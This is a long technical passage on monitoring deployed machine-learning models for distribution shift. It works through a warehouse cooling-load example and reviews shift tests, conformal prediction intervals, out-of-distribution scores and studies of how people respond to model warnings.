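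In the simpler test, one of three sensor layers was out of position by 0.01 units. The method found the offset to within 0.001 when measurement noise was low or moderate, but the error grew quickly once the noise was about as large as the offset. In the other test, each cell of an energy detector had lost part of its sensitivity. The method's typical error in estimating the remaining sensitivity was 0.018, compared with 0.056 for a simple ratio of each cell's old and new averages. Evidently, patterns across many cells contain information that is lost when each cell is averaged separately. Ali and colleagues still recommend using the method alongside ordinary calibration.

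In these simulations, the same mixture of particles struck the detector before and after the damage, an advantage that an outdoor thermometer lacks. If the operator matched July's readings to the spring rows, the method would treat the whole 12 °C of summer warming as a sensor fault. Matching July to last July would be safer, but the estimated offset would still include any real difference between the two summers. The method is better suited to the difference between two thermometers' readings, on which the weather has little effect.

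### Whether the shift harms the predictions

A real shift may leave the predictions as good as before. In the card-payment data, many features shifted without a consistent loss of performance. In the warehouse, a change from 5 °C to 10 °C doesn't affect the load, and a model that has learned the formula will keep predicting 20 kW. Tests for harmful shift therefore use the model as well as its inputs.

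Detectron, a test by Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, looks for disagreement among models that all fit the training data. It works as follows:

1. Train new classifiers of the same type as the deployed one. They must agree with it on the training data but disagree with it as often as possible on the recent, unlabelled rows.
2. Do the same with rows held back from the training period in place of the recent ones. Repeat this about 100 times to learn how much disagreement is normal.
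3. Raise an alarm if the disagreement on the recent rows exceeds 95% of the results from step 2.

The new classifiers can disagree on the recent rows without becoming worse on the training data only when the training data leave the answer for those rows open. To prioritize agreement on the training rows, Ginsberg and colleagues weight the rows so that disagreeing on every recent row counts for less than agreeing on one more training row.

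The table compares the share of shifts that Detectron and other tests detected, at a 5% false-alarm rate, on data sets where a shift had already lowered accuracy. The Detectron figures are for a variant that measures how uncertain the predictions from its group of classifiers are.

| Data and test | 10 recent rows | 20 recent rows | 50 recent rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-disease records, Detectron | 45% | 88% | 100% |
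| Heart-disease records, old-versus-new classifier | 15% | 51% | 98% |
| Small photographs, Detectron | 35% | 56% | 92% |
| Small photographs, old-versus-new classifier | 3% | 4% | 4% |

Detectron needs very few recent rows and no recent labels, but it does need the original training data and enough computing time to train many models. Because all the shifts tested were harmful, the results don't show how often it flags harmless ones. It also works only for classifiers. Ginsberg and colleagues leave models that predict a number, such as a cooling load, to future work.

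Even an adapted version could fail on the warehouse's straight line. Ginsberg and colleagues stop training a disagreeing model once its performance on familiar data falls by more than 5%. Under a similar limit, a straight line's prediction at 27 °C could change by only about 3 kW, but the true load there is 15 kW above the original line. The permitted lines would therefore roughly agree even though all of them were wrong. Ginsberg and colleagues acknowledge this weakness for model families that are too simple.

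Another approach is to monitor feature attributions, which divide each prediction among the features. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's attribution is its coefficient times its distance from the average, so temperature's attribution in the warehouse's straight-line model is 0.82 × (T − 15) kW. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) calculate attributions for old and new rows and train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. The method needs the model and the inputs, but no labels.

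In one of their artificial examples, the outcome was the product of two features, and the correlation between the features rose from 0 to 0.2. With 50,000 rows from each period, KS tests on the separate features did not detect the change (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60). The same tests on the attributions gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. The method can also ignore a shift in a feature that the model doesn't use, even though a test on that feature would flag it.

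A change in attributions shows that the model is behaving differently, but not necessarily that its predictions are worse. If the model has learned the correct formula, its attributions change in a hot July because the load really is higher. With only one feature, the attribution is the prediction minus the average prediction, so the method adds nothing to monitoring the predictions. Mougan and colleagues accept that no method can, in general, predict a loss of accuracy without labels. For example, a new loading door can make the predictions less accurate without changing the readings or the attributions.

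Labels allow a direct test. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, raise an alarm only when the error has clearly risen by more than an amount the operator is willing to tolerate:

L(t) > U + ε

- U is an upper confidence bound on the model's error under the original conditions, which the operator calculates from labelled rows that the model did not learn from.
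- L(t) is a lower confidence bound on its error since then, after t new labels.
- ε is the tolerated increase.

An ordinary confidence bound is valid for a single check, so an operator who checked it every hour would eventually get a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas use bounds that hold at all times simultaneously. If the error hasn't risen by more than ε, the probability of ever raising an alarm stays below a chosen limit, such as 5%. Their method allows labels to arrive late and some to be missing.

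The method requires a loss with a known maximum, so the warehouse operator could count each error above 10 kW as a miss. The straight line misses about 3% of hours in spring and about half in a summer averaging 25 °C. With 300 held-back rows and a tolerated increase of ten percentage points, even a crude version of the bounds would raise an alarm after about 65 labelled hours. The guarantee assumes independent outcomes, but a few hot days can produce a long run of related errors, so the real false-alarm rate could be higher than 5%.

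### Comparisons of detectors that use labels

Many older detectors also monitor a model's errors, but without such a guarantee. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) compared ten of these detectors, at their default settings, on 16 data streams. Gradual changes were generally harder to detect than abrupt ones. This is a problem for a warehouse where the weather and the thermometer both tend to change gradually.

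The ranking also depended on the model that produced the errors. In a preliminary test with a gradual change, Iovine and colleagues scored three detectors on false alarms, delay and missed changes. A detector called DDM had the best score (29.6) when it monitored a simple probabilistic classifier and the worst (1.1) when it monitored a decision tree. The three detectors missed between 20% and 80% of the changes across the three models. An operator therefore can't rely on a published ranking and should test a detector with the model it will monitor. Spoek and colleagues chose a KS-based detector called KSWIN to trigger retraining for district heating because it had been the most accurate in an earlier benchmark. KSWIN was not among the ten detectors that Iovine and colleagues tested.

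Oda tried to make the comparison fairer by adjusting each detector until it raised no false alarms on unchanged artificial data. DDM and a variant raised false alarms at every setting. The Page–Hinkley test became so insensitive that it missed every change in one type of stream, and ADWIN missed 60% of them. The adjusted detectors still raised alarms when only the inputs had shifted, which would have led an operator to retrain for the wrong reason. Oda's own monitor, which checks inputs and errors separately, made no mistakes in this test, but it was tested only on artificial streams, with much simpler changes than those in a building's weather.

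## Estimating how far to trust one prediction

A test on a week of readings can show that conditions have changed, but the warehouse's control program sets the number of chillers to start for a single hour. The operator can attach a confidence score, a prediction interval or a distance from the training data to that hour's prediction. All of these depend on old data, so the operator has to know how a shift affects them.

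### Why a model's confidence stays high

A classifier usually gives a probability with its answer. It is calibrated if those probabilities match how often it is right, so that 88% of the predictions made with 88% confidence are correct. Suppose the endpoint predicts whether the warehouse needs a second chiller. In the training data, 50% of the hours at 22 °C needed one, as did 88% of the hours at 24 °C, and the model has learned both figures correctly. If the thermometer then starts to read 2 °C high, an hour at 22 °C is recorded as 24 °C, and the endpoint reports an 88% chance that a second chiller is needed when the true chance is 50%.

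Unfamiliar readings cause a different problem. Neural networks usually turn a raw score z for each class into a probability with the softmax formula:

probability of class i = exp(z_i) / sum over all classes of exp(z_j)

The softmax formula compares the classes with one another and doesn't account for how familiar the input is. If the score for "second chiller" keeps rising with temperature, the model is more confident at 35 °C, where it has no training rows, than at 24 °C, where it has many. Balditsyn, Lalanda and colleagues (2025) note in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Machine Learning-Based Pervasive Systems* that softmax scores often overstate confidence, both for wrong answers and for inputs unlike the training data.

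In temperature scaling, a common correction, the operator divides all the raw scores by one constant, the "temperature", before applying the softmax. With raw scores of 6 and 0, the model is 99.8% confident, and a constant of 2 lowers this to 95%. The operator chooses the constant that makes confidence match accuracy on held-back rows. Those rows come from the old conditions, so the correction may stop fitting after a shift, just as confidence stopped matching accuracy for most of Jourdan and colleagues' gas-sensor classifiers.

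### A 90% interval for the cooling load

For a model that predicts a number, a prediction interval does the work of a confidence score. Split conformal prediction can build one around any model. For the warehouse's straight line and a target of 90% coverage, it works as follows:

1. Hold back 300 of the 1,200 rows and fit the line to the other 900.
2. On each held-back row, calculate the absolute error, which is the distance between the true load and the prediction.
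3. Sort the 300 errors and take the 271st smallest. (The rank is 0.9 × 301, rounded up.) Call this error q.
4. For each new reading, return the range from the prediction minus q to the prediction plus q.

The method assumes that the new hour is exchangeable with the held-back hours, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any of the 301 ranks, so it is among the 271 smallest with probability 271/301, or just over 90%. This holds even if the model is poor, but the interval will then be wide.

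For the warehouse line, q is about 5 kW. The line is off by more than that when the air is above 22.6 °C or below about 6 °C, which happens in about 10% of the spring hours.

The 90% coverage rate is an average over all hours, so it is a poor guide to any particular hour. At 25 °C, the endpoint returns an interval of 26 to 36 kW, but the true load is 41 kW. The interval misses the true load in every hour above 22.6 °C, even in spring, when overall coverage is exactly 90%.

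The choice of held-back rows also affects the intervals' width and coverage. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compares holding back random rows with holding back whole engines, using simulated jet engines that each supplied many rows. Holding back random rows made the intervals 10–30% narrower and lowered coverage on new engines by 2 to 6 percentage points. The model had already seen other rows from the same engines, so its errors on the held-back rows were smaller than they would be on new engines. The warehouse operator should likewise hold back whole days, because neighbouring hours resemble each other.

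### How far coverage can fall

If the average temperature rises to 25 °C, the endpoint still returns ±5 kW, but coverage falls from 90% to about 31%, the share of hours below 22.6 °C.

A general bound limits the loss. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. "The interval contains the true load" is an event, so its probability can't fall by more than that distance:

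coverage after the shift ≥ 90% − total variation distance

*Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (Choi, 2026) gives a version for weighted calibration rows, which reduces to this one when all the weights are equal. The distance is between the joint distributions of inputs and outcomes, but under covariate shift it equals the distance between the input distributions. For two bell curves of equal width whose means are δ standard deviations apart, the distance is 2Φ(δ/2) − 1, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x.

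| Average temperature | Total variation distance | Lowest coverage the bound allows | Actual coverage of ±5 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 °C | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 20 °C | 38 points | 52% | 70% |
| 25 °C | 68 points | 22% | 31% |
| 27 °C | 77 points | 13% | 19% |

The straight line comes fairly close to the worst case because its errors are largest in the hours that become common. A model with the correct formula would lose no coverage, even though the distance between the old and new temperatures would be the same.

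Coverage losses on real data can be much smaller. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues shifted the inputs of a data set on aircraft wing sections, and the average coverage of split conformal intervals fell from 90.2% to 82.2%.

### Reweighting the calibration errors

Tibshirani and colleagues' remedy, weighted conformal prediction, gives an importance weight to each held-back error and to the new input. Errors from conditions that have become more common count for more. The operator sorts the errors from smallest to largest and adds up their weights until the sum reaches 90% of the combined weight of all the errors and the new input. The error at that point becomes q.

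The method needs a sample of new inputs to estimate the weights, but no new labels. It also needs old and new inputs to overlap and the relation between input and outcome to stay the same. If those conditions hold and the weights are exact, coverage is at least 90% again.

The resulting interval can be too wide to use. In a summer averaging 25 °C, the warehouse's straight-line model needs an interval of about ±24 kW to cover 90% of hours. At 25 °C the endpoint would return 7 to 55 kW, which hardly helps a control program decide how many chillers to run. A model with a bend at 18 °C would need a far narrower interval, so fixing the model would be better here than adjusting the interval.

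If the new input's weight is more than a ninth of the sum of the others, the weights of the held-back errors make up less than 90% of the total weight, so the interval becomes infinite and the method in effect abstains. The 300 weights in the warehouse add up to about 300 on average, which puts the limit at about 29 °C. More than a fifth of the summer hours are hotter than that.

Lawal and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction and 11 other methods on seven engineering data sets, with a target of 95% coverage. Where old and new inputs overlapped, the weighted method abstained (returned an infinite interval) less often when the held-back rows had a larger effective sample size. It abstained on 76% of inputs at an effective size of 7, 54% at 12, and at most 1% above 120. On the six data sets where exact weights could be calculated, it abstained on 28% of inputs with exact weights and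 26% with estimated ones. An operator who gets too many infinite intervals therefore needs more held-back rows that resemble the new inputs, rather than better estimates of the weights.

Effective sample size doesn't fully determine the calibration's precision. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) compares three shifts that reduce the effective size equally. The variance of the calibration was 0.246 when the large weights fell on large errors and 0.114 when they fell on small ones. The warehouse is an example of the higher-variance case, because its hottest hours have both the largest weights and the largest errors.

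Lawal and colleagues also tested harder shifts, in which the new conditions had little or no precedent in the training data. Average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always return an interval. Their failures took different forms:

- **Trees.** Intervals from tree-based models stopped moving at the edge of the training data. On the heating load of simulated buildings with more glass than any in the training set, they covered only 2–4% of the true values.
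- **Gaussian processes.** These models widen their intervals away from the training data. On data from a ship's gas turbine, one version covered every true value, but its intervals were twice as wide as the outcome's entire range.
- **Ensembles.** The disagreement among five neural networks was usually larger where their errors were larger, but not by enough. Average coverage was 60%.

The weighted method abstained on 85% of these inputs. For a power plant on days hotter than any in its training data, it abstained on 95%, and its intervals contained the true value for 93% of the rest. For concrete older than any in the training data, it gave finite intervals for 3% of inputs, and only 67% of those contained the true strength, so a finite interval does not prove that the input is safe.

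Weighting doesn't correct for a biased thermometer either. If the warehouse thermometer reads 2 °C high in spring, the coverage of the ±5 kW interval falls to about 75%. The weights are calculated by comparing new readings with old ones, so they would adjust for slightly warmer weather instead of the thermometer's error.

### Adjusting the interval as true loads arrive

If labels keep arriving, the operator can correct the interval without knowing what has changed. Gibbs and Candès, in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), update the miss rate that the method aims for after every outcome:

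next α = current α + γ × (target miss rate − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the last interval missed and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the step size. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α by 0.009, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.001. The adjustments balance when there is one miss for every nine hits. Starting from α = 0.10, twelve misses in a row would push α below zero, and the interval would be infinite until enough hits brought α back above zero.

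El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, extend the method to labels that arrive τ steps late. The delay splits the updates into τ separate sequences, each of which learns from only one outcome in τ. If every sequence starts at α = 0.10, their guarantee becomes

|average miss rate − 10%| ≤ τ × (0.9/γ + 1) / N

where N is the number of predictions so far. With γ = 0.01 and loads that arrive after one hour, the average miss rate is within 9.1 percentage points of the target after 1,000 hours. With a delay of one day, the same assurance takes 24,000 hours, or almost three years.

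This guarantee needs no assumption about how the data change, but it covers only the long-run average. The endpoint's intervals could miss the true value for most of a hot afternoon, then offset those misses by being too wide at night. Gibbs and Candès also bounded the error at a given moment, under stronger assumptions. A follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), lists three of them: the size of the shift is known, the data follow a particular random process, and nobody refits the model. It argues that none can reasonably be expected to hold in practice, and derives a similar bound without them.

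How much a delay matters depends on how long errors persist. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay by the "memory" of the errors, the time in which their autocorrelation falls to about 37%. With an hourly autocorrelation of 0.95, the memory is about 20 hours, and the correlation between errors a day apart is only about 0.29. In their simulations, this ratio explained the method's performance well when the errors themselves were correlated, but less well when only the size of the errors varied over time or when conditions switched between distinct states.

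### When inputs and outcomes shift together

Weighted conformal prediction corrects for changed inputs, and online adjustment needs a steady supply of labels. Choi studies a case between the two, in which both the inputs and their relation to the outcome may have changed and the operator has only old labelled rows and new readings. The method assumes that the weight of each old row has the form

weight = exp(β · φ(x, y)) / constant

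where φ(x, y) is a list of quantities that the operator chooses, such as the reading, the load and their product. The coefficients β say how strongly the new conditions favour high values of each. For any β, the old rows imply how often each reading should now occur, so the operator picks the β that best reproduces the new readings. The resulting weights then go into the conformal calculation.

An optional step, "tilting", also adjusts the model's predicted outcome probabilities before the operator calculates the errors. Choi compared the options on artificial data in which one kind of outcome rose from 22% to 75% of cases and the inputs became noisier. The target was 90%.

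| Correction | Coverage | Average length of the prediction set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5% | 1.49 |
| Weights for the inputs only | 81.5% | 1.73 |
| Weights for inputs and outcomes | 90.4% | 2.19 |
| The same weights, with tilting | 89.9% | 1.53 |

These results depend on being able to infer from the readings how the outcomes have changed. When Choi removed the link between the inputs and the kind of outcome, coverage fell to 72.7% with weighting alone and to 49.3% with tilting. On a recording of drifting gas sensors, weighting alone kept coverage near 91% in two late batches, but tilting lowered it to 74.0% in one and 83.0% in the other. Choi knows of no reliable way to decide without new labels whether to tilt.

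The method would not work for the warehouse's new loading door, because the door doesn't change the outdoor readings. Weights also can only make combinations of reading and load that are already in the old data more or less common. With the door, an hour at 27 °C needs 56 kW, and no old row has that load at that temperature.

### Distance from the training data

An interval that is far too narrow doesn't show that the input is unusual. A distance score measures how far the input is from the training data. For a single feature, the simplest score is the number of standard deviations from the training mean, which is 2.4 for a reading of 27 °C.

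With several features, the Mahalanobis distance also accounts for correlations:

distance² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x is the new input, μ is the training mean and Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances. Suppose that warm hours in the training data were usually dry, with a correlation of −0.8 between temperature and humidity. An hour two standard deviations warmer and two drier than average has a distance of 2.1. If it is instead two standard deviations warmer and two more humid, the distance is 6.3, although neither reading is remarkable on its own.

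Environmental scientists use a related idea, the area of applicability, when they extend a map from measured sites to places without measurements. They scale the features, give more weight to those that matter most to the model, and measure how far each new place's features are from those of the most similar training site. They then divide this distance by the average distance between training sites to get a dissimilarity index. In cross-validation, the model predicts groups of sites held back from training, and the cut-off for the index reflects how far those sites typically are from the rest. The scientists assume that the cross-validated error applies to places below the cut-off, and they mark places above it as outside the area of applicability.

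In the warehouse, two randomly chosen training temperatures differ by 5.6 °C on average. If the hottest training row is at 31 °C, a reading of 35 °C is 4 °C above it, so its index is 4/5.6, or about 0.7. A reading of 27 °C probably has a training row within about 0.1 °C, so its index is about 0.02.

Neither figure gives the size of the error. At 27 °C the input is familiar by this measure, but the straight line's prediction is 15 kW too low. Readings of −5 °C and 35 °C are equally far from the training mean. The tree from the earlier example is exactly right at −5 °C, where the load is still 20 kW, but its prediction is 19 kW too low at 35 °C. A distance also can't reveal a biased thermometer if the readings stay within the usual range.

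For images, sound and brain recordings, the distance between raw inputs is a poor measure of their similarity. *TRUST-LAPSE* (Bhaskhar, Rubin and Lee-Messer, 2022) instead compares embeddings, the shorter lists of numbers that a neural network computes from its inputs before choosing a class. It compares a new input's embedding with those of a sample of training inputs, using the Mahalanobis distance and the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings match in direction. It multiplies the two to get the input's "mistrust" score. A second test compares the latest 25 or 50 scores with scores from the training sample, because a run of unusual inputs is stronger evidence of a shift than a single one.

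The single-input score distinguished shifted inputs from familiar ones with an AUC of 0.77 on recordings of brain activity and 0.74 on speech, about 0.10 higher than the methods it was compared with. An AUC of 0.77 means the score would still rank a random familiar recording as more suspicious than a random shifted one about 23% of the time. Bhaskhar and colleagues tested only classifiers, though they expect the approach to extend to models that predict numbers.

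### Red and green flags for wearable sensors

Balditsyn and colleagues combined a distance score with two other checks. Their model recognizes activities such as walking from the motion sensors in phones and watches. Each prediction gets a green flag if it seems reliable and a red one if it doesn't, according to three checks:

- **Reconstruction error.** A neural network tries to restore hidden parts of the signal. It does this badly for signals unlike those it learned from.
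- **Distance.** The check measures how far the signal's embedding is from the nearest cluster of training signals.
- **Dropout.** The classifier runs 100 times with random parts switched off. If the answers vary a lot, the prediction is uncertain.

Each check's threshold is the value that 99% of familiar validation signals stay below. In the combined version, a signal gets a red flag if it fails any check. The table shows how often the flag was appropriate, meaning green for a correct prediction or red for a wrong one.

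| Check | New activity | New person | New data set | Familiar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 77.0% | 71.2% | 54.7% | 79.6% |
| Distance | 70.2% | 73.0% | 70.3% | 80.3% |
| Dropout | 20.9% | 73.9% | 39.9% | 80.6% |
| All three | 78.5% | 71.4% | 80.3% | 78.7% |

A different check did best on each kind of shift. Dropout was the best for a new person but nearly useless for a new activity. The new activity was running, which the classifier had no label for, so all its predictions there were wrong and the score is the share that got a red flag. Dropout can detect only inconsistent predictions, and the network was consistently wrong on most of those signals.

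The combined version keeps every red flag that a single check raises and can add more. The extra flags help when most predictions are wrong, as with running, but hurt slightly when most are right, which explains the combined version's lower score on familiar data.

The figures for familiar data are inconsistent with the rest of the paper. Balditsyn and colleagues report a classifier accuracy above 95% on that data, and each threshold flags about 1% of signals. At least 94% of each check's flags should then have been appropriate, but the table shows about 80%, and the paper doesn't explain the gap. The differences between checks are large enough to be informative, but the percentages don't reliably indicate how often such a flag would be right elsewhere.

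### Estimating current accuracy without labels

An operator may also want to tell the caller the model's current accuracy before any labels arrive. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) describes the main open-source method, confidence-based performance estimation. If a classifier is calibrated, 88 of 100 predictions made with 88% confidence should be correct, so the average confidence is an estimate of accuracy. The estimate can remain valid when only the inputs shift. For example, most July hours are far above 22 °C, where the chiller model is confident and usually right, so the estimate and the real accuracy rise together.

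The estimate fails when the relation between the readings and the outcome changes, because the model's confidence doesn't change with it. Solozobov points out that the estimate then usually overstates performance, just when the operator most needs an accurate figure.

Solozobov demonstrated the blind spot on 590,540 card and online payments. Solozobov trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days, then used three label-free indicators to track the model's scores, inputs and uncertainty over the next five 30-day windows. The indicators fed into a combined rating of the evidence that the model was still reliable. A shift counted as detected if this rating fell more than 0.05 below its value on the unaltered data.

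| Artificial change | Windows in which the indicators detected it |
|---|---|
| Noise added to three inputs | 5 of 5 |
| Noise added to inputs, and some labels changed | 5 of 5 |
| Fraud cases relabelled as legitimate, inputs unchanged | 0 of 5 |

The zero follows from the design, because the indicators use only the inputs and the model's outputs. Relabelling changes neither, so the indicators had exactly the same values as on the unaltered data. But the model's F1 score, which is 1 for perfect fraud detection and 0 for none, was 0.008 in the last window with the relabelling and 0.142 without it. Part of that difference arose because the relabelling also cut fraud to 0.2% of payments.

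The indicators detected input shifts perfectly, but a detected shift does not always make the model's predictions measurably worse. They flagged the first window with added noise, where the model's F1 score was 0.179, compared with 0.178 without noise.

The operator could train a second model to predict the size of the warehouse line's error from the temperature. The second model could learn from the few warm training rows that the line is usually about 15 kW too low at 27 °C, which a distance score can't show. Once the loading door was installed, the true error at 27 °C would be 24 kW, but the second model would still estimate 15 kW.

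Solozobov concludes that operators have to check some true outcomes at intervals shorter than the longest undetected failure they could tolerate. In the warehouse, the measured loads from one warm afternoon would be enough to show the door's effect.

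## How people and software respond to a warning

The warehouse's operator can attach a warning, an interval or a distance score to each prediction, but these change the number of chillers only if the recipient acts on them. Experiments suggest that people correct predictions about unfamiliar cases too little unless somebody points those cases out. A program with a fixed rule responds only to the fields its developer planned for. Language-model agents can read any message, but they often accept the prediction anyway.

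### One adjustment for mild and hot hours

Suppose a supervisor can change the straight-line model's predictions before the chillers start. At 15 °C the line predicts 22.5 kW and the true load is 20 kW, so the best adjustment is to subtract 2.5 kW. At 27 °C the line is about 15 kW too low. If the supervisor compromises by adding 6 kW at both temperatures, each adjusted prediction will be wrong by almost 9 kW.

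DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) call this habit naïve adjusting in *Warnings and Endorsements*. Their participants could adjust an algorithm's predictions. Some cases were inliers, with feature values like those in the training data, and others were outliers, for which the algorithm had to extrapolate. The researchers measured how far each participant's final answer was from the optimal prediction.

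In the first experiment, participants who faced a mixture of inliers and outliers had deviations 143% to 176% larger than participants who faced only one kind. Someone who sees only hot hours can make the same adjustment each time, but with a mixture they have to tell the two kinds apart.

The second experiment tested a warning that told participants when a case's feature values were outliers and an endorsement that told them when the values were inliers.

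| Message | Average reduction in deviation |
|---|---|
| Warning on outliers | 35% |
| Endorsement on inliers | 28% |
| Both | 49% |

Adding the endorsement on inliers to the warning on outliers cut the remaining deviation by about another fifth. In principle, the endorsement adds no information, because a participant who gets a warning on every outlier could work out that all the other cases are inliers. Participants apparently didn't draw the full conclusion from a missing warning.

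The messages reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. If the 49% applies to the deviations in the first experiment, people with a mix of cases would still deviate 24% to 41% more than people with only one kind.

A message that only marks readings as inside or outside the training range could mislead people near the boundary. If the hottest training row is at 31 °C, a reading of 32 °C is outside the range, but the model is hardly worse there than at 31 °C. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues call such cases "fringeliers". Their third experiment included some, and both messages still helped.

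People make a similar mistake with information that the model lacks. In *The Indispensable Human in the Age of AI*, Balakrishnan describes experiments in which people mixed their own prediction with the algorithm's in roughly constant proportions, whether or not they knew something it didn't. This raised their prediction errors by 20% to 61%. Telling them which variables the algorithm used cut the error by 25%. Advising them to start from its prediction and adjust it only for what they alone knew cut the error by another 21%. A supervisor who learns that the cooling model uses only outdoor temperature can see that it doesn't account for the new loading door.

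### Scores beside a prediction

An operator can produce a numerical score more easily than an explanation. Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, converted measures of how unusual an input is into a "confidence score" from 0 to 100. They scaled it so that 95% of familiar inputs would score 90 or more.

They then showed 192 online participants results from three health applications, which used skin photographs, lung sounds and movement recordings. Each person judged 24 scenarios, half with the score and half without. The interface always gave the model's accuracy as 90%. After each result, participants rated how much they trusted it and whether they would make a medical decision based on it.

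High scores raised trust and low scores reduced it. The effect size was 0.475 for familiar inputs and 0.317 for unfamiliar ones (0.1 usually counts as small and 0.3 as medium). The effect on medical decisions was much weaker, at 0.200 and 0.158. Participants also learned something about which inputs the models could handle. When they later had to pick the inputs that would get a high score, their choices overlapped moderately with the right ones, most of all for photographs.

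Park and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios were hypothetical, so participants faced no consequences for a bad decision. The study also measured trust and willingness to act, not whether people made better decisions. Raees and Papangelis (2026) explain in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice, and that a person can trust a system more without getting any better at telling the two apart.

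The score was also unreliable for small shifts. On a second collection of skin images, the classifier's accuracy fell from 92% to 74%. At the threshold that passes 95% of familiar images, the two detectors behind the score flagged only 10% and 26% of the new images. Between 74% and 90% of the new images would therefore have scored 90 or more, so people would have seen a reassuring score for most of the images that needed a warning.

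Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) measured decisions directly in *Beyond Predictions* by asking 272 people to judge from census details whether somebody earned more than $80,000. Each person had ten practice cases and 40 that counted towards a bonus, and learned after every case whether the answer was right. The AI was correct on 80% of the cases.

One group saw the AI's confidence in each prediction. Another saw the AI's overall accuracy and how often it was right about similar people (for example, 82.5%). To group similar people, the researchers trained a decision tree to separate the AI's correct predictions from its mistakes, and treated each branch as a group.

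| What participants saw | Average share correct |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Predictions only | 79.0% |
| Predictions and a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Predictions with the AI's confidence in each | 82.5% |
| Predictions with the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than the group without AI. Behzad and colleagues recruited that group separately, so the comparison isn't fully randomized. The gain was also small. A participant who copied every prediction would have scored 80%, and the best group beat that by one case in 40.

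Telling people about overall accuracy made them follow the AI more often but didn't significantly improve their scores. A single accuracy figure doesn't help people decide which predictions to reject.

Behzad and colleagues chose the cases so that the figures would be misleadingly high for half of the AI's mistakes. People who saw either figure were more likely than those who saw only predictions to reject a wrong prediction when the figure was low, but also more likely to accept one when it was high. The second result is a concern for the chiller model, which can become overconfident when the thermometer reads high.

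A low confidence score doesn't always make people more careful. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, a researcher described an experiment in which people became more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. If that holds for the warehouse, showing a supervisor a prediction with a low confidence score could be worse than showing no prediction.

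Describing where a model fails may be more useful than giving a score. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, gave people short descriptions of how an AI performed on particular kinds of cases. The 225 participants looked for fake reviews or classified satellite images or birds. The descriptions could raise accuracy by helping people spot more of the AI's failures and by leading them to rely on it more where it was accurate. For the cooling model, such a description might be "usually too low above 25 °C", so the supervisor would also know which way to adjust.

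TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* describes a study in which Peters and Scharlau had people classify images with advice from an AI. The researchers deliberately reduced the AI's quality during the experiment, which resembles a model degrading in use. Encouraging participants to be generally sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to worsen it, presumably because people who are sceptical of all advice also reject good advice.

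### Missing warnings, wrong labels and frequent alarms

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance. Interventions such as explanations improved it in seven experiments, made it worse in five and had no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the 22 used novices, so the results may not apply to an engineer who has run the same cooling plant for years. Because the results are mixed, an operator can't assume that added information will help.

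A warning on some outputs can make the others seem safer than they are. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) studied this with news headlines. In an experiment with 5,271 participants, warnings on some false headlines modestly reduced belief in those headlines. But people who saw the warnings also rated unlabeled false headlines as more accurate than a control group did. A second experiment, with 1,568 participants, found the same pattern in what people would consider sharing.

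Pennycook and colleagues show that a rational reader can make this inference. Suppose that a share b of the endpoint's predictions are bad, that its warnings catch a share s of the bad ones, and that good predictions never get a warning. Then

share of bad predictions among those without a warning = b(1 − s) / (1 − bs)

If 30% of predictions are bad and the warnings catch half of them, about 18% of the predictions without a warning are bad. A supervisor is right to trust these more than the average prediction, but one who believes the warnings catch 90% of bad predictions will expect only 4% to be bad. The harm is in overestimating what the check covers. For instance, the lack of a warning from a temperature check is no evidence that the building is unchanged.

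In the second headline experiment, marking some true headlines as verified eliminated and even slightly reversed the effect, because unlabeled headlines no longer looked approved. An endpoint's endorsements could do the same, since a response with neither a warning nor an endorsement would then mean that nobody had checked the input.

People may also believe an endorsement that is wrong. *People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong* (Horne and Nevo, 2025) reports three experiments with 1,313 participants, in which people relied on erroneous labels on news headlines. Horne and Nevo suggest that readers are used to mostly correct labels written by humans, and carry this habit into settings with more errors. They conclude that choosing carefully what to label matters more than trying to label everything that is false.

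An endorsement based only on the training range would be wrong in this way at 27 °C, where the straight line's prediction is far too low. The operator can avoid this by basing it on the model's measured errors at similar temperatures.

The effects measured with news headlines are unlikely to be the same size for cooling-load predictions. Readers of headlines often have political loyalties, and they rarely find out whether a headline was true. A supervisor has no such stake in the prediction and can see the measured load an hour later, which should correct some false impressions.

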